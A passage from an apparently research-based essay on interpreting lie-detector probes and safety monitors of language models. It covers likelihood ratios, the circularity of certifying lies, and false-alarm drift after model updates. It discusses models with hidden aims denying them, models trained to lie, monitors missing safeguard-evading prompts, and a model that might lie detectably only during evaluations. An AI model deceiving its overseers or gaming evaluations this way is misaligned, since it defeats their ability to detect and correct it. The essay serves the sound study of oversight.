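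The gap between prompted and trained lies matters most when estimating whether a model has a hidden aim. Suppose the probe catches only 5% of deceptive transcripts from models with hidden aims, which may have learned to lie in training, but still catches 73.2% of those from other models. In the running example of a million transcripts, 17,228 would then raise an alarm, and 7,347 of those would be deceptive. P(D) after an alarm would be 43%, not much below the earlier 47%. But only 180 of the alarms would come from models with hidden aims, so P(H) would be 1.04%, compared with 1% before the alarm. Rigidity fails badly here, because only 1.4% of the deceptive transcripts that raise an alarm come from models with hidden aims, while Jeffrey's rule would use 16.8%.

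To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to behave like the models with a secret about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.5 on these prompted denials too, so it seems to miss this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that training caused its drop.

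GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. Its likelihood ratio could still be as low as 2.8 or much higher, depending on its false-positive rate. The researchers' choice of test cases also helped it.

### Certifying a lie requires a lie detector

To measure a true-positive rate, a tester needs transcripts that definitely contain lies. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so the tester has to establish that the model believes something it denies, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, which excludes the hardest ones.

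For the 13 trained models, the researchers read the reasoning and discarded any transcript in which it did not clearly show the hidden belief. This favours a judge that reads the same reasoning. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 lies show up in the reasoning, and that the judge catches 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. A test on the 600 would give a true-positive rate of 90%, but the rate for all 1,000 is 58%. An observer who relied on the test would overstate an alarm's likelihood ratio by about half and understate the share of lies the judge misses by a factor of four (10% instead of 42%).

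A judge can do much worse when it has no reasoning to read. When judging prompted lies, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.98 on the reasoning model GLM-5.1 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before it replies.

Other ways of certifying beliefs also have problems. Llama 3.3 70B, which earlier researchers often used to build test models, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. A confession from that model is therefore poor evidence of a hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues also tested their gender models on new tasks that did not mention the belief. The models acted on it in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. This supports the labels, but it can't show what a model believed while writing a particular reply.

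Labelling errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. When the researchers rechecked a public dataset of lies told under pressure, their automated checker gave a different label to 13% of the answers labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the original labels were wrong in all these cases, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would appear to catch 49% and flag 10%, and its likelihood ratio would appear to be 4.7 instead of 73. Most of this drop comes from the lies labelled as honest, because each one the probe catches is counted as a false alarm.

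In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the organisers asked each model the same question several times without pressure to lie, and treated a consistent answer as its belief. EleutherAI, a research group that led the contest for most of the month, had a small language model answer each question and then judge the tested model's reply against its own knowledge. This reached an average AUROC of 0.926 without using any activations. As EleutherAI acknowledges, the method detects false or inconsistent claims and could miss a belief that the tested model never puts into words. General knowledge is also little help in checking a model's denial that it has a hidden aim.

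### Can a silent probe support a 95% claim?

The most ambitious use that Cooney and colleagues consider for lie detectors is to support claims such as "model M does not believe it has goal G", with a probability of at least 95%. Suppose a model denies having the goal, the observer gives a 20% chance that the denial is a lie, and the probe raises no alarm. With the running example's rates,

odds of a lie = (0.2 / 0.8) × (26.8% / 99%) = 0.068.

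The probability of a lie is then 6.3%, so the observer can be only 93.7% confident that the denial is honest. With this prior, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would have to catch at least 79.2% of lies to support the claim.

The probe would have passed with the 96% true-positive rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported on a set of role-playing lies. That rate would leave a 1.0% chance that the denial is a lie. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the paper. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses, while the paper describes averaging the scores within each response first. With the threshold corrected, the rate fell to 73.2%.

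The correction has little effect on what an alarm means. In the running example, P(D) after an alarm falls from 54% to 47%. But the share of lies that the probe misses rises from 4% to 26.8%, so the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence of honesty.

The next table gives the probability that the denial is a lie after the probe raises no alarm, for several true-positive rates and priors. The false-positive rate is 1% throughout, and the last two rows use the rates implied by the tests on trained models.

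| True-positive rate | Prior of 10% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (original threshold) | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 73.2% (corrected threshold) | 2.9% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 31% (Did-You-Lie probe, trained lies) | 7.2% | 15% | 41% |
| 5% (Goldowsky-Dill probe, trained lies) | 9.6% | 19% | 49% |

A false denial of a learned goal is much more like the trained lies than like role-play, so the last two rows are more relevant. Neither probe supports the claim, even with a prior of 10%. A second reading that flagged no lie would lower the 6.3% to 1.8% if the probe's misses were independent, but would change nothing if the probe missed the same lies every time.

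Cooney and colleagues conclude that claims this strong are well beyond current methods. They also point out that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Its denial would then be sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the goal.

### When the model changes under the probe

An operator may set a threshold once and keep it when the developer replaces the model. Shire and Kim tested this with linear probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They studied 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 main comparisons.

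False alarms rose most when a chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the original. The last column of the table applies the running example's base rate of 1.19% to harmful prompts.

| Mistral-7B | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a flagged prompt is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.01% | 39.6% | 39 | 32% |
| After it, same threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% | 5.2 | 5.9% |
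| After it, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% | about 35 | 30% |

Even for a probe that caught every harmful prompt, the ratio would have fallen from 99 to 6.6. An operator still using the old ratio would think about a third of flagged prompts were harmful, when the figure was about 1 in 17.

AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in this comparison, too little to serve as a warning, and it changed by no more than that in any of the other main comparisons. The false-positive rate can rise even when AUROC doesn't change. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score, harmful and harmless alike, raises the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1% to 15%. The order of the prompts stays the same, and so does AUROC. Real updates also changed how spread out the scores were. In tests with predictions fixed in advance, Shire and Kim could account for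 the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of those 10 were among the nine comparisons where the old model had no chat training and both versions received raw text without the usual chat format. In the other nine, most of which started with a model already trained for chat, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim can't separate the effects of update type and input format, so the results don't show how often a routine update would change the rate this much.

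In the comparison where the false-positive rate fell, one chat version of Mistral-7B replaced another. That rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The likelihood ratio for an alarm rose roughly ninefold, while the ratio for silence rose from 0.26 to 0.64, which made silence weaker evidence that a prompt was harmless. An operator who counted only false alarms would have thought the probe had improved.

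### When the inputs change

A detector's error rates can also change while the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained to detect requests for cyberattacks in short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

Averaging scores across tokens explains part of the problem. Suppose 50 tokens of a prompt form a harmful request and score 5 each, while every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −1.97, because the ordinary text outweighs the request. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes which learn to give some tokens more weight raised too many alarms on long prompts. The team's new designs, which use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, did better on long prompts. To perform well across several kinds of change, probes also needed varied training data.

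The researchers also combined the probe with a language model. They accepted the probe's verdict when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining 8% or so of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either system alone, although the error bars were wide. Conversations with several turns, and prompts written to evade a model's safeguards, remained only partly solved. An observer can see how long a prompt is and use a separate likelihood ratio for long ones, but may not be able to do the same for prompts written to evade safeguards, because they may not recognise them.

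Gao counted 14 false alarms in 75 safe cases from a probe on agents that read malicious instructions, a rate of 18.7% at a threshold meant to give 10%. Combining the probe with a text monitor gave a rate of 20.0%. The probe caught 52.6% of the positive cases and the combination caught 57.9%, so their likelihood ratios were about 2.8 and 2.9. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the ratios would have been 5.3 and 5.8. These ratios are approximate because each case contained ten attempts at the same task, and 31 of the 82 cases included both safe and unsafe attempts.

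The probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases was a secondary version that averaged activations over the whole request. It also raised no false alarms at that threshold, so the absence of an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave the operator no information. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore classed the evidence from this benchmark as insufficient.

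Thresholds held up better on two other benchmarks, where Gao combined activations with evidence from the text. With false positives limited to 5%, the system for detecting high-stakes requests had a false-positive rate of 0.7% and caught 64.2% of those requests, a likelihood ratio of 97. A system that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had a false-positive rate of 2.4% and a true-positive rate of 71.9%, a ratio of 30. Some requests in the refusal benchmark had also appeared in the training data, but the ratio was 34 on the 762 that had not. Measured rates can therefore hold for new cases that resemble the ones used for calibration.

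#### Scores that mean something else

A probe's scores can be badly wrong even when it ranks cases fairly well. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions. They wrote each question and answer in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, and trained the main probe on the textbook style.

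Expected calibration error averaged 0.341, or 34 percentage points, across the 16 combinations of model and style. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression did worse because they had too little data for it.

The test sets were balanced, so a calibrated score of 0.8 would again mean a likelihood ratio of 4. If the score were too high by the average error of 34 points, only 46% of the answers with that score would be correct. The ratio would then be 0.85, making the score slight evidence that the answer was wrong. If the score were too high by 13.5 points, the error after Platt scaling, the ratio would be about 2.

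Ranking also got worse, by an amount that depended on what changed. AUROC averaged 0.775 on textbook-style questions. It fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties, 0.10 on other writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two new sets of exam questions. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote some questions from the hardest set in the format of the training set, the result did not improve. They suspect the way the examiners wrote the wrong answers caused the drop, but did not test this directly.

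A probe can even rank cases in the wrong order. EleutherAI tested five linear probes and found that each gave lies significantly lower scores than honest replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. In the contest, a Did-You-Lie probe supplied as a baseline had an AUROC of 0.338 for Google's Gemma 3 on one dataset and 0.705 on another. When a probe is inverted, high scores tend to be evidence of honesty. An observer who applied the earlier ratio of 73 to those scores would become much more confident of deception when they should become less confident.

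### How the three views respond

Jeffrey's rule contains no error rates, so updating the model does not change the formula. A human reviewer may allow for the update when forming a judgement, but an observer who copies a displayed 0.8 before the update will copy it just as readily after.

On the likelihood view, a ratio applies only to one probe and threshold, on one version of a model and one population of cases. When any of these changes, the observer should re-estimate the ratio from new data or, if there are none, average over the rates they think possible. The tests on trained lies show how wide that range should be. For a lie that a model learned in training, the observer should give true-positive rates of 5% and 31% at least as much weight as 73.2%.

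The frequency view treats an updated model or a new type of task as a new population, so someone has to test the probe again before its scores can justify any probability. On this view, observers should set no threshold if they have too few independent cases (fewer than 59 safe ones for a 5% limit). This avoids false precision, but it leaves them without a probability or threshold for the first transcripts from a new model, when they may have to decide whether to release the model.

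### What re-measurement can repair

An operator can remeasure the false-positive rate with little effort by running the same 1,000 harmless prompts through each new version of the model. At a rate of 1%, about 10 should raise an alarm, while the largest rise that Shire and Kim measured would produce about 151 alarms. Even 20 alarms would be hard to attribute to chance, since an unchanged rate would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. A fall to 5 would be less conclusive, because an unchanged rate would produce 5 or fewer about 7% of the time.

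The operator can then choose a new threshold from the same prompts. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Monitoring AUROC is a poor substitute for measuring the false-positive rate. Across all the layers Shire and Kim examined in those nine comparisons, a check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% of those cases and correctly passed 89.8% of the others.

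The stored prompts need to resemble real traffic. At one of the model's middle layers, the false-positive rate on safe prompts designed to look unsafe rose from 5.3% to 48.0% after the Mistral update. For traffic like that, an alarm's likelihood ratio couldn't exceed about 2, whatever the rate on ordinary prompts.

A new threshold doesn't restore the old true-positive rate. For Mistral, the rate fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold, and on a second dataset it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. Measuring the new rate requires positive examples. An operator whose probe flags harmful prompts can reuse old labelled prompts, because changing the model doesn't change whether a prompt is harmful. A deception probe is harder to retest, because the old examples are lies that the old model told. The tester has to get the new model to lie and then certify that it did, which brings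 back the circularity. About 40 certified lies would be enough to distinguish a 74% rate from a 37% rate, but even that many of the right kind may be hard to get.

Frequent testing also can't correct for a model that behaves differently during tests. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and tell subtler ones in use. They propose contests in which one team trains models to evade detectors and another tries to catch them, but their own experiments did not test detectors against models trained to evade them.

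The false-positive rate alone puts an upper limit on how strong an alarm can be as evidence of lying. But unless the operator also knows what share of lies the probe misses, they can't tell whether a reading below the threshold is strong evidence of honesty or no evidence at all.
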